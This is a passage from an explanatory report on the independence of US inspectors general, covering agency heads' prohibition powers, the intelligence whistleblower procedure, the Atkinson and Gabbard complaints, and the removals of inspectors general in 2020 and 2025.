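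Kristi Noem, the secretary at the time, denied blocking the inquiries and complained that Cuffari wanted unfettered access to everything in the department. Her general counsel wanted more justification for each request. Cuffari answered that he had never asked for unlimited access, and that the general counsel had cited no law that limited his access.

The prohibition power still served as a threat. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, objected that the department kept reminding the IG's office of the power and had demanded a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal ones. The department's spokeswoman correctly told Government Executive (2026) that the power was part of existing law and that a secretary was entitled to use it. Greenblatt, a former Interior Department IG, agreed in *Statement on DHS Inspector General Threats* that the power exists but argued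 that the department's conduct struck at the core of IG independence. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because an IG who knows that the secretary is reviewing the list may drop the most sensitive inquiry without being ordered to, and then nobody has to notify Congress.

The Defense Department has an internal rule against informal refusals, an instruction it issued in March 2013. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013), the instruction forbids any officer, employee, service member or contractor to deny the DoD IG access to records, whatever their classification or format. Only the secretary may do so, by using the statutory power. This clear rule would help an auditor facing a stubborn program manager. But the IG's staff are entitled to the records only "once appropriate security clearances and access are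 substantiated", and a delay at that stage stopped Cuffari. The department can also change its own instruction without asking Congress.

### Special access programs

The Defense Department's 2010 directive on special access programs required the DoD IG to maintain a dedicated staff trained to audit and investigate these programs. The IG can then have a few people ready to join a program's access list when an audit requires it.

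This helps only with programs the IG knows about. Some special access programs are unacknowledged, meaning their existence is secret from anyone not on the access list. An IG who is not on the list cannot request the program's records, so no official has to refuse a request or use a prohibition power. For example, the National Security Agency's IG was not told about the agency's warrantless surveillance program until months after it began. With luck, an auditor might still notice a payment or a building that nobody can explain.

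Congress also knows less about some programs than about others. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report on special access programs each year to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses. A new program cannot start until 30 days after the department has notified these committees. But the secretary can waive the requirement to include information in these reports if including it would "adversely affect the national security". The secretary then gives the information only to the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee, which is eight people, or twelve if the Appropriations subcommittees on defense are counted separately. Officials call a program handled this way a waived special access program.

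A waiver does not reduce the DoD IG's right to records, since it limits only what the department reports to Congress. But it weakens the IG's recourse after a refusal. If the secretary shut the IG out of a waived program, the IG's statement would have to go to four committees. Two of them, Senate Homeland Security and House Oversight, are not defense committees, and most members of the other two would not know that the program existed. The IG would probably have to write something so vague that few of its readers could act on it. The same would be true of a waived government AGI project.

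### Are the powers justified?

The main argument for these powers is that informants and allied intelligence services may stop sharing secrets if more people can see them. William Webster made this argument against an independent IG at the CIA. Each person who learns the name of an informant inside a hostile government adds to the informant's danger, even if that person is an auditor with a clearance. Aldrich Ames, for example, was a CIA officer with a clearance who sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

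The Ames case also supports the other side. Radsan treats it as a failure of the CIA to police itself, one that cost lives and crippled American intelligence in the Soviet bloc. The facts of many abuses at the agency took years to come out, partly because its officers are trained to hide what they do. The secrecy that protects informants also protects officers who have made serious mistakes or broken the law.

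The one documented use of a prohibition power supports the existing powers less than it first seems to. Reno had a good reason to act, since an informant's life may have been at risk. But Bromwich had already finished his investigation, and his staff had interviewed Blandon. The danger came from publishing the report. IGs in intelligence agencies can classify their reports, and the law requires the IC IG and the CIA's IG to take care to protect sources and methods when writing theirs. To justify stopping an inquiry altogether, an agency head would need to show that it is dangerous for even the IG's cleared staff to know about the program. That may be true during a raid or while an informant is escaping, for example, but such cases would usually justify a delay of weeks or months, whereas the powers allow an indefinite ban.

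Unlike an informal refusal, a formal prohibition requires a named official to take responsibility and Congress to be told. This safeguard is weaker when the inquiry concerns that same official. The CIA's statute addresses a similar problem for urgent concerns, which are serious complaints that employees bring to the IG and intend for Congress. The IG normally sends these to the director, but if the director finds that one would create a conflict of interest, the U.S. Code requires the IG to send it to the DNI, who takes over the director's part in the process. The prohibition powers have no such rule, so a CIA director can stop an investigation of the director's own conduct by determining that vital national security interests require it.

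## Why were inspectors general removed in 2020?

Over six weeks in April and May 2020, President Trump removed or replaced the officials running five inspector general offices. The first was Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. Trump publicly objected to how Atkinson had handled an "urgent concern," a serious complaint that an intelligence employee intended for Congress.

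### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

An intelligence employee who takes a classified complaint straight to a member of Congress risks losing a clearance or a job, and possibly prosecution. The urgent-concern procedure offers a lawful way to do it. For complaints that go to the IC IG, the U.S. Code now sets out four steps:

1. The employee sends the complaint to the IG in writing. Contractors' employees can do the same, as can former employees if the complaint concerns their time in the job. If writing is not feasible, the IG must write down a spoken complaint.
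2. The IG has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The clock starts when the employee confirms that they want Congress to have it.
3. The IG sends the complaint and the decision to the DNI.
4. The DNI has seven days to forward both to the two congressional intelligence committees, with any comments.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within 21 days.

If the IG does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may go directly to either committee. The employee must first notify the DNI through the IG, then get and follow the DNI's directions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for the DNI to give these directions, and it bars courts from reviewing what the DNI or the IG does under the procedure. The IG must tell the employee about each action within three days. The employee can also tell the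 committees at any point that a complaint exists and when it was made.

The main kind of urgent concern is a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. Lying to Congress about such an activity and retaliating against someone for reporting an urgent concern also qualify, but disagreements about policy do not.

### The complaint about the Ukraine call

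On 12 August 2019 Atkinson's office received a complaint about a July phone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complainant, who worked in an intelligence agency, had not heard the call, but had reportedly been told by White House officials that Trump pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a potential rival in the 2020 election, and Biden's son.

Atkinson used his full 14 days and sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, on 26 August. He noted some signs of political bias in the complainant but found the complaint credible and considered it an urgent concern. He reasoned that a request for foreign help in an election fell within the DNI's responsibilities because the DNI leads the agencies that protect US elections from foreign interference.

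Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. His general counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether he had to, and on 3 September the office answered that he did not. It explained why in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). At the time, the law defined an urgent concern as a problem with an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the DNI. The president is not part of the intelligence community, and the office considered the call diplomacy. In its view, an IG should "watch the watchers" by checking how intelligence agencies behave, and leave foreign threats to the agencies themselves.

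The office concluded that the deadlines had never applied. It reasoned that Maguire had no duty to forward a complaint that was not an urgent concern, even if Atkinson thought it was one. It said a possible crime should be reported to the Justice Department, which already had the complaint.

Atkinson told the House intelligence committee on 9 September that he had received a complaint, without describing it. In a letter eight days later, he reported that he and Maguire had reached an impasse (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He disagreed with the Justice Department's view but considered himself bound by it. He had asked to tell the committee at least the general subject of the complaint, but Maguire had not given permission. He also worried that an employee who used the procedure in good faith might lose protection from reprisals if officials later decided that the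 complaint fell outside the definition.

Atkinson's letter fulfilled the IC IG's duty to tell the committees about unresolved disputes with the DNI. In a later letter, the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) acknowledged that his notice began the talks with Congress that led Trump to release the complaint and a transcript of the call. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

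Other IGs supported Atkinson. In October 2019, the chair and vice chair of CIGIE, the IGs' joint council, sent the Office of Legal Counsel a letter that 65 permanent and acting IGs had also signed, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). They called the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", as The Washington Times (2019) reported, and asked the office to withdraw or change it. They argued that Congress had given the decision to the IG, and that employees would stop reporting wrongdoing if an agency head could overrule it. They also pointed to a second allegation, that White House lawyers had hidden the transcript in a computer system meant for highly classified intelligence.

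The Office of Legal Counsel did not change its position. It replied that the law let the IG decide only whether a complaint appeared credible, and gave no one the final say on whether it was an urgent concern. Every official had to apply the definition. The office knew of no rule against using the computer system in that way, and Maguire had testified that the White House's handling of transcripts was outside his authority. The office added that other laws still protected complainants from reprisals.

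The office had a reasonable argument about the definition, since the wording tied an urgent concern to matters within the DNI's responsibility. The result was harder to defend, because if nobody had the final say, the DNI's view prevailed simply because the DNI held the complaint, even if it concerned the DNI's own conduct.

Congress has since changed the law on both points. The definition in the U.S. Code now covers any intelligence activity "of the Federal Government" that is a matter of national security, and within the executive branch only the IG decides whether a complaint is an urgent concern. A lawyer could still argue that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, but a DNI could no longer withhold a complaint on that ground.

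### Michael Atkinson

On 3 April 2020, Trump notified the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee that he was removing Atkinson. Trump had nominated Atkinson, who had served as a confirmed IG since May 2018. Trump wrote that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson and put him on administrative leave the same day, so Atkinson kept his title for the 30-day notice period but could not do his job.

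Trump gave a fuller explanation the next day, saying that Atkinson had done a "terrible job", had taken a "fake report" to Congress, and was "Not a big Trump fan", in remarks quoted in the New York City Bar Association's *Independent Inspectors General Are Essential for a Lawful Federal Government*. Atkinson said in a statement that he believed he had lost the president's confidence for "having faithfully discharged my legal obligations", according to CNN's *Former intelligence community watchdog addresses recent firing* (2020). Both men more or less agreed that the complaint was the cause, but they disagreed about whether Atkinson had handled it properly.

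Tulsi Gabbard took Trump's side when she was DNI. In April 2026 her office published transcripts of Atkinson's closed testimony. The accompanying press release, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand accounts, interviewing only four people and never asking for the transcript of the call. It also revealed that the complainant had not told Atkinson's investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic staff on the House intelligence committee.

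It is fair to criticize the complainant's omission, and Atkinson could at least have asked for the transcript. But he had only 14 days, and the law required him to judge whether the complaint appeared credible, not whether it was true. Gabbard's office also claimed that he ignored the Justice Department and sent the complaint to Congress anyway, but the letters from 2019 contradict this. Atkinson wrote on 17 September that he would abide by the opinion and could not reveal even the subject of the complaint. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote a month later that Maguire, after consulting it, had supported Atkinson's notice to the committees.

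The press release also disclosed that Atkinson had contacted the IGs at State, Justice and Defense to ask whether they could continue the work if someone stopped him. ODNI presented this as an abuse of the process. But an IG who expects to be blocked has good reason to ask, and Atkinson was later blocked, as he had expected.

### Glenn Fine

Trump could move faster against the next three officials because the Senate had not confirmed any of them to the post. When an IG's post is vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets someone run the office as acting IG for a limited time. This is usually the first assistant, the deputy who takes over by law, but in 2020 the president could often pick someone else. After that time runs out, nobody can use the acting title until the president nominates a permanent IG, though the deputy can usually keep doing the same work under the agency's own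 rules.

News reports called Glenn Fine the acting inspector general of the Department of Defense, but Anne Joseph O'Connell explains in Brookings' *Watchdogs at large* that his right to that title had expired in late 2017. He had led the office since then as principal deputy inspector general.

On 30 March 2020 the chair of CIGIE chose Fine to lead the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs set up to oversee more than $2 trillion in relief spending. In early April Trump nominated Jason Abend as the DoD IG. This restarted the Vacancies Act's time limit on acting officials, and on 6 or 7 April (accounts differ) Trump used the Act to make Sean O'Donnell the acting IG at Defense. O'Donnell also kept his job as the Environmental Protection Agency's IG. Fine became a deputy again, so he could no longer chair the pandemic committee. He resigned from the department about two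 months later.

The New York City Bar Association was probably wrong to argue that Trump broke the notice rule by replacing Fine without warning Congress, because the rule protected only confirmed IGs. Todd Garvey concluded in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020) that the Vacancies Act appeared to allow Trump to replace acting IGs.

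The association argued more convincingly that Trump could not have been reacting to Fine's work on the committee, because Fine had not yet started it. Fine's office did other work that an administration might dislike, including regular reports on US military operations abroad, but the timing suggests that the motive was the relief money. When Trump signed the relief law on 27 March, he also said he would not let a separate IG for pandemic spending report to Congress without presidential supervision.

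### Christi Grimm

Christi Grimm, the principal deputy inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services, had been running the IG's office there since January 2020. In late March her staff surveyed more than 300 hospitals about the pandemic, and on 3 April the office reported shortages of tests, protective equipment and medical staff. Trump called the report "just wrong" and a "fake dossier", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (McCarthy, 2020).

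On 1 May Trump announced that he would nominate Jason Weida, a federal prosecutor, as the department's permanent IG. He took no other action against Grimm. McCarthy writes that she returned to her job as principal deputy, while O'Connell notes that she kept carrying out the vacant post's duties in that job.

A president has to nominate someone when an IG's post is vacant, so the nomination alone would have been unremarkable. It looked like a punishment because Trump had spent part of the previous month attacking Grimm's report and suggesting it was politically motivated, without identifying any error in it.

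### Mitch Behm

Mitch Behm, the deputy IG at the Transportation Department, had been its acting IG since 1 February. On 15 May Trump replaced him with Howard "Skip" Elliott, a political appointee who headed the department's pipeline safety agency. The vacancy was recent enough that the Vacancies Act let Trump do this without nominating anyone, though he also announced a nominee.

Behm had inherited a review of whether Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, had favored Kentucky to help her husband, Mitch McConnell, the state's Republican senator and the Senate majority leader. Elliott kept his pipeline job, so he worked for Chao while running the office that was investigating her.

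The evidence of a motive is weaker here than in the other cases. Three House committee chairs counted 13 ongoing investigations and 11 ongoing audits involving the secretary's office, so a change of leadership at almost any time would have interrupted sensitive work. Elliott's conflict of interest was a serious problem regardless of why Trump chose him.

### Steve Linick

Also on 15 May, Trump notified Congress that he was removing Steve Linick, the State Department's IG since 2013. Linick was a confirmed IG, so the notice rule applied. Trump again wrote that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in the IG, and again put a replacement in charge before the 30 days had passed. He chose Stephen Akard, a political appointee who ran the department's Office of Foreign Missions. Akard left the IG's office after less than three months. Presidents must choose IGs for ability, without regard to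 party, but in 2020 this rule did not cover acting IGs.

Three days after the letter, Trump said he did not know Linick and had fired him because Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, had asked him to. Linick was investigating Pompeo at the time. News organizations reported two inquiries. One examined how the department had bypassed Congress to sell billions of dollars of arms to Saudi Arabia. The other examined whether Pompeo had made a staff member run personal errands for him and his wife.

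Pompeo at first said the dismissal could not have been retaliation because he had not known about the investigations. He later acknowledged that he had answered written questions for one of them. Linick told two House committees in June that he had tried to interview Pompeo about the arms sale shortly before being dismissed, and that he had heard no valid reason for the dismissal.

### Why the counts differ

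| IG | Date in 2020 | Status | Legal means | Reason given to Congress | Work under way or just finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atkinson, intelligence | 3 April | Confirmed | Removal on 30 days' notice, with immediate leave | Lost confidence | 2019 Ukraine complaint, already finished |
| Fine, Defense | 6 or 7 April | Principal deputy running the office | Nomination, then a new acting IG | None required | Oversight of pandemic relief, about to start |
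| Grimm, Health and Human Services | 1 May | Principal deputy running the office | Nomination of a permanent IG | None required | Report on hospital shortages |
| Behm, Transportation | 15 May | Acting | New acting IG | None required | Review of Secretary Chao |
| Linick, State | 15 May | Confirmed | Removal on 30 days' notice, with a new acting IG | Lost confidence | Inquiries into Secretary Pompeo |

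Counts of these cases range from one to five. McCarthy noted on 19 May 2020 that, technically, Trump had fired only Atkinson so far, because Linick's notice period was still running and the other three had gone back to their old jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020) lists two removals, Atkinson's and Linick's. Garvey's paper for the same organization also counts the naming of new acting IGs at Defense and Transportation, for a total of four, but leaves out Grimm. News reports usually said five.

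The law distinguishes sharply between firing an IG and replacing an acting one, but this did little to reassure the affected offices, since an acting IG could lose the job overnight without any explanation to Congress. Many offices had no confirmed IG. According to Brookings, seven of the 15 cabinet departments lacked one at the end of July 2020, and the CIA had not had one for five and a half years.

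### Removals before 2020

Trump defended himself on 18 May by saying that every president had probably got rid of more IGs than he had. This was true of Ronald Reagan, who removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs on 20 January 1981, his first day in office. Members of both parties objected, and he later renominated five of them. L. H. Fountain, who chaired the House subcommittee that investigated the removals, said the worst damage came from the impression that IGs were political appointees who should expect to leave with each administration.

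Later presidents did not repeat this. George H. W. Bush asked the IGs to resign in 1989 but withdrew the request after they and Congress protested. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2020 that IGs had since stayed in their posts through every change of president.

Barack Obama removed one inspector general, Gerald Walpin of the Corporation for National and Community Service, a small agency that funds volunteer programs. On 11 June 2009 Obama told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Walpin, and put him on leave for the notice period. Senators complained that this explanation was too vague. On 16 June a White House lawyer sent them more detail, including an account of a board meeting at which Walpin had seemed disoriented.

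Walpin sued and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the explanation met the law's "minimal statutory mandate". It also suggested that putting an IG on leave did not count as removal, since the Act delayed dismissal by 30 days but gave the IG no right to keep working during that time. The case gave Trump a precedent for both the wording of his letters about Atkinson and Linick in 2020 and the decision to put them on leave.

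Trump chose particular IGs to remove in 2020. At least four of the five had recently criticized his administration, were investigating one of its senior officials, or had alerted Congress to the existence of a complaint about Trump himself. Obama's first explanation to Congress for removing an IG was as thin as Trump's. Reagan removed far more IGs than Trump did in 2020, but he removed them all at once, before any had examined his administration.

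### Is lost confidence a reason?

Trump defended the two formal removals by saying that a president needs full confidence in the people he appoints. The Justice Department had long held a stronger version of this view. When Congress was drafting the 1978 Act, the department objected that even requiring the president to give reasons would improperly restrict his exclusive power to remove his appointees. Congress rejected that argument and kept the requirement.

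Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had defended IGs under presidents of both parties, led a bipartisan group of senators who wrote to Trump on 8 April 2020. They told him that saying he had lost confidence in an IG, "without further explanation", did not satisfy the Act. They also asked him to justify putting Atkinson on leave at once, which they thought amounted to removing him without notice.

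After the Walpin ruling, Trump had the stronger legal argument, but the senators more accurately described what Congress had wanted. Garvey quotes the Senate committee's report on the 1978 bill. The committee did not require the president to have "cause" to remove an IG, but it expected some justification beyond the fact that the IG's work "embarrasses the executive". In 2008 Congress moved the notice to 30 days before a removal so that it would have time to discuss the reasons with the president.

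A removal cannot be usefully discussed unless the president gives specific reasons for it. A president may lose confidence in an IG who is incompetent, or in one who has competently reported something embarrassing, and Trump's two letters would have fitted either case. Grassley and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", and Congress adopted that wording in 2022.

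### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In 2025 another urgent concern stalled, this time at the step where the DNI must tell an employee how to contact Congress. The complaint was about Gabbard, then the DNI. Christopher Fox, the IC IG since October 2025, outlined its two allegations in a letter to the intelligence committees, according to Bertrand's CNN report *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. The first was that the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report had been "restricted for political purposes". The second was that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing.

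The complainant's lawyers set out the dates in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). It is one side's account, though it relies on Fox's letter for several important points:

- **21 May 2025:** The employee completed the complaint.
- **4 June:** Tamara Johnson, the acting IC IG, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not determine whether they appeared credible.
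- **6 June:** The employee asked, through the IG, for Gabbard's directions on contacting the committees.
- **9 June:** After receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second.
- **June 2025 onward:** The IG's office asked Gabbard's office about the directions at least once a month.
- **2 February 2026:** Fox wrote to the committees.

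The lawyers said that they and their client learned of Johnson's second finding only from Fox's letter. If so, the IG's office seems to have broken the rule requiring it to report each action to the employee within three days.

Gabbard finally approved sending the complaint to Congress on 30 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Only the "Gang of Eight" could read it, meaning the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. They saw a heavily redacted copy and had to return it.

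Gabbard's office blamed the delay on the amount of classified detail in the complaint. Gabbard told Fox in December that she had not known anyone was waiting for her directions. Fox wrote that the underlying intelligence report was the most sensitive his office had ever received with an urgent concern, so some delay was understandable. But in 2020 his office had handled a complaint so sensitive that it had to be delivered by hand, and the law doesn't excuse a DNI from giving directions because the material is secret.

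Lawmakers split along party lines. Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republicans who chaired the two committees, dismissed the complaint as an attack on Gabbard (Klepper, 2026, *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law had required Gabbard to send the complaint within 21 days.

Warner's reading is open to question. The 21 days clearly apply when an IG finds a complaint credible, but Johnson had not found this one credible. The employee therefore had to go to the committees directly, and Gabbard's general counsel pointed out that the law sets no deadline for giving the necessary directions. The employee's lawyers conceded that this might be "technically correct". They threatened to sue, but the ban on judicial review would make a suit difficult unless a court decided that failing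 to act is not an "action" under the law.

On 24 February Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the employee still had no directions. They had also asked for the underlying intelligence report, but they wrote in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that Gabbard's office had refused to provide an unredacted copy because of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. They called this unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether Trump had actually claimed the privilege.

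Atkinson alerted Congress to his dispute with Maguire four weeks after receiving the Ukraine complaint. In the Gabbard case, alerting Congress took more than eight months, although the same duty to report an unresolved dispute applied. Atkinson's dismissal may have taught his successors to be cautious, but no public evidence proves this, and Johnson's doubts about the allegations may have made the matter seem less pressing.

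The IG's independence was also in question. Mark Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, objected in his *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* that Gabbard had placed one of her top advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the IG's office while it was handling the complaint. Her spokeswoman said that Kirk was there as part of the transition and had found evidence of politicization. Fox had also advised Gabbard before he became the IG. He told Congress that he would probably not have called the complaint an urgent concern, but that he had to respect Johnson's decision.

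Fox deserves some credit for that. His remark also shows a weakness in the change Congress made after the Ukraine complaint. The IG alone now decides what counts as an urgent concern, so a DNI with a sympathetic IG no longer needs a Justice Department opinion to stop a complaint.

By July 2026, Gabbard was no longer DNI and Bill Pulte was acting DNI, according to *ODNI urged to revoke security clearances for ex-Jack Smith team* (Deese, 2026). If the employee was still waiting for directions, Pulte now had the duty to give them, again with no deadline.

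## Did the protections that Congress passed in 2022 hold?

In December 2022 Congress passed the Securing Inspector General Independence Act, largely in response to the removals of 2020. The Act still let a president fire an IG for any reason, but it required the president to explain the decision to Congress beforehand, restricted suspensions in the meantime, and limited who could run the office afterward. Trump broke the notice rule on the fifth day of his second term. He has mostly followed the rule about replacements, but within months he began installing allies in a way the Act still allowed.

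### What the 2022 law requires

Presidents already had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an IG, and the 2022 law required them to include detailed, case-specific reasons. If the Intelligence Community IG is removed after an investigation of the IG, the U.S. Code also requires the notice to name the investigators and, if they have finished, give their findings. Congress can then check an accusation of misconduct against the evidence. The directors of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appoint their agencies' IGs and must give the notice themselves.

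The limits on suspension address what happened to Michael Atkinson, who spent his whole notice period on leave. According to the Congressional Research Service, a president must now usually tell Congress 15 days before suspending an IG. During the 30 days before a removal, the president can suspend the IG only after finding that the IG may threaten employees or the government's interests. "The government's interests" could cover a lot, but the president must justify the finding in writing.

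The replacement rule is the most detailed. When an IG leaves, the first assistant becomes acting IG. The president can choose someone else only from among people who already work in an IG's office, and for the IC IG the U.S. Code sets these conditions:

- The person worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy, or is already an IG.
- The person's pay is at least that of a GS-15.
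- The person has shown ability in auditing, law, investigations or a similar field.
- The president gives Congress 30 days' notice and explains why this person should replace whoever is running the office.

Under this rule, Trump could not have made Skip Elliott acting IG of the Transportation Department or Stephen Akard acting IG of the State Department, because neither worked in an IG's office. He could still have made Sean O'Donnell acting IG of the Defense Department after 30 days' notice, because O'Donnell was already an IG.

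Within 15 days of a removal, the acting IG must also report to Congress on the work the office had under way. This duty falls on the acting IG, so it still applies when a president ignores the notice rule.

Joe Biden was the first president to use the new rules. In March 2024 he told Congress that he intended to remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, and described an ongoing misconduct investigation. Senator Grassley thought this explanation was inadequate. In May, Biden gave notice that a senior official from the Interior Department's IG office would replace the acting IG at Commerce. Biden followed the required procedure in both cases, so they did not test what would happen if a president ignored it.

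### The firings of January 2025

On the night of Friday, 24 January 2025, the White House personnel office told a group of IGs by email that Trump had removed them. The two-sentence message cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers, networks and buildings. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number removed at 17. They included Robert Storch, the DoD IG.

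Trump had not notified Congress. Mike Ware, who chaired CIGIE and was one of the 17, replied to the White House the same day that its action was not legally sufficient to dismiss a Senate-confirmed IG.

The suspension rule never applied because Trump skipped the notice period. Congress had written the rule to stop a president from making that period meaningless.

The White House later called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies. It made the same accusation against the whole group, but the law requires reasons specific to each case. Trump also kept Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, although Cuffari's fellow IGs had recommended in 2024 that Biden consider removing him for misconduct. If the aim had been to remove bad IGs, Cuffari would probably have been dismissed first.

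Critics have suggested another motive. American Oversight's *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* notes that several of the 17 had looked into companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of the president. Storch's office, for example, had opened a review in late 2024 of whether SpaceX was following reporting rules that protect state secrets. The overlap is weak evidence of motive because Musk's companies deal with so much of the government that almost any large group of IGs would have included some who had examined them.

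The firing of Paul Martin, the IG for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), looks more like retaliation. In February 2025 his office published a report that warned about the effects of dismantling the agency. Trump fired him the next day without giving a reason.

By May 2026 Trump had removed about 20 IGs in his second term. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, links several of the removals to critical reports or to whistleblower disclosures that an IG had passed to Congress. Public Citizen also says Trump has removed more IGs than all other presidents combined. That seems right, but only by a small margin, because Reagan removed 15 in a day.

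### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the fired IGs sued on 12 February 2025, including Storch, Ware, and Christi Grimm. Trump had attacked Grimm's report on hospital shortages in 2020, before she became the permanent IG at Health and Human Services. The eight asked the court to declare the firings ineffective, stop their agencies from obstructing them, and award back pay.

The government argued that the law did not make a president wait 30 days after telling Congress, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*. It also argued that limits on removing IGs violated the president's constitutional powers. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires notice at least 30 days before the removal, and it would have helped little anyway because Trump had sent no notice. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's IG until Trump fired him with the others, nonetheless filed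 a brief supporting the government.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. Law & Crime reported that she traced the requirement for detailed reasons to Trump's first-term firings of inspectors general. He gave Congress no reasons for the 2025 firings.

Reyes nevertheless refused to reinstate the IGs, though she wrote that they had "deserved better from their government". Courts normally issue that kind of order only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot make good later. Nobody disputed that Trump could remove IGs if he followed the procedure, so he could have sent Congress a proper notice and fired them again a month later. Reyes therefore concluded that the IGs had lost 30 days of work, and that this "is not irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025).

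At a hearing in March, Reyes also worried that Trump could immediately put reinstated IGs on leave. The 2022 law makes that harder than she seemed to assume, because he would first have had to determine that each one posed a threat.

Her main point is hard to rebut because Congress wrote the protection as a right to 30 days' notice, which gives an IG about 30 more days in the job. The notice is mostly for Congress's benefit. It gives members time to ask which investigations a firing will interrupt, and back pay cannot restore that chance. In legal terms, Congress lost more than the plaintiffs did, but neither chamber was a party to the case. Chuck Schumer and 28 other Senate Democrats did file a brief supporting the IGs.

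Reyes postponed the remaining questions, including back pay, until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled in June 2026. On 20 July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of 24 August.

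An award of back pay might not deter a future president. If the court assumes that Trump would otherwise have fired the IGs lawfully a month later, each might receive about a month's salary. They could get more if the court treats the firings as void.

### What the replacement rule prevented

Trump has treated the replacement rule differently. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed the appointments in *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Executive Functions. As far as he could tell, every time Trump passed over a first assistant, he chose someone who met the 2022 conditions and wrote to Congress to explain why.

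Trump has sent the letters, though he says in them that he is writing as a courtesy and does not concede that Congress can limit his removal power. Most Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant when Goldsmith wrote, and people who already worked in IG offices were running most of the affected offices.

Goldsmith does not really explain why an administration that ignored one part of the law would obey another. One possible reason is that the administration wants its fraud cases to succeed, and the target of an investigation might challenge a subpoena from an acting IG whose appointment was unlawful.

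The rule seems to have mattered at the Pentagon. After Storch's dismissal, Steven Stebbins, a career official, became acting DoD IG. He investigated Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss a military operation, and issued a report very critical of Hegseth. Goldsmith was surprised that Hegseth let Stebbins finish. He thinks the affair was too embarrassing to defend, and notes that both parties' leaders on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the review. But under the 2020 rules, Trump could have given the office to one of Hegseth's political appointees halfway through the investigation, which the 2022 law prohibited.

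Timing made the rule unusually effective in 2025. A candidate must have spent 90 days in an IG's office during the year before the vacancy, so when posts fell vacant on the administration's fifth day, no one it had brought into government could qualify unless they were a sitting IG.

That advantage is disappearing now that some IG offices have political appointees in posts below the IG. The rule does not require a candidate to be a career official, so an appointee who has spent 90 days in one of these posts, at high enough pay and with suitable experience, could become acting IG at the next vacancy. Any IG the Senate has confirmed since 2025 could also fill the vacancy.

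The rule also restricts whom a president may choose as acting IG, but not the president's motive for the choice. René Rocque, the acting IG at the Education Department, told Congress that officials were stonewalling her review of the department's staff cuts. Trump soon replaced her, which the law allowed because the new acting IG came from an IG's office. Her successor's final report still included a section on the information the department had withheld.

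Experience in an IG's office doesn't guarantee independence either. Brian Harrison, a career official whom Trump made acting IG at Housing and Urban Development (HUD), told staff that Congress had meant IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". NOTUS obtained a recording of the remark. Its *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* also quotes a senior official at an IG's office who said acting career officials elsewhere were too frightened to do much.

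### Eight new inspectors general

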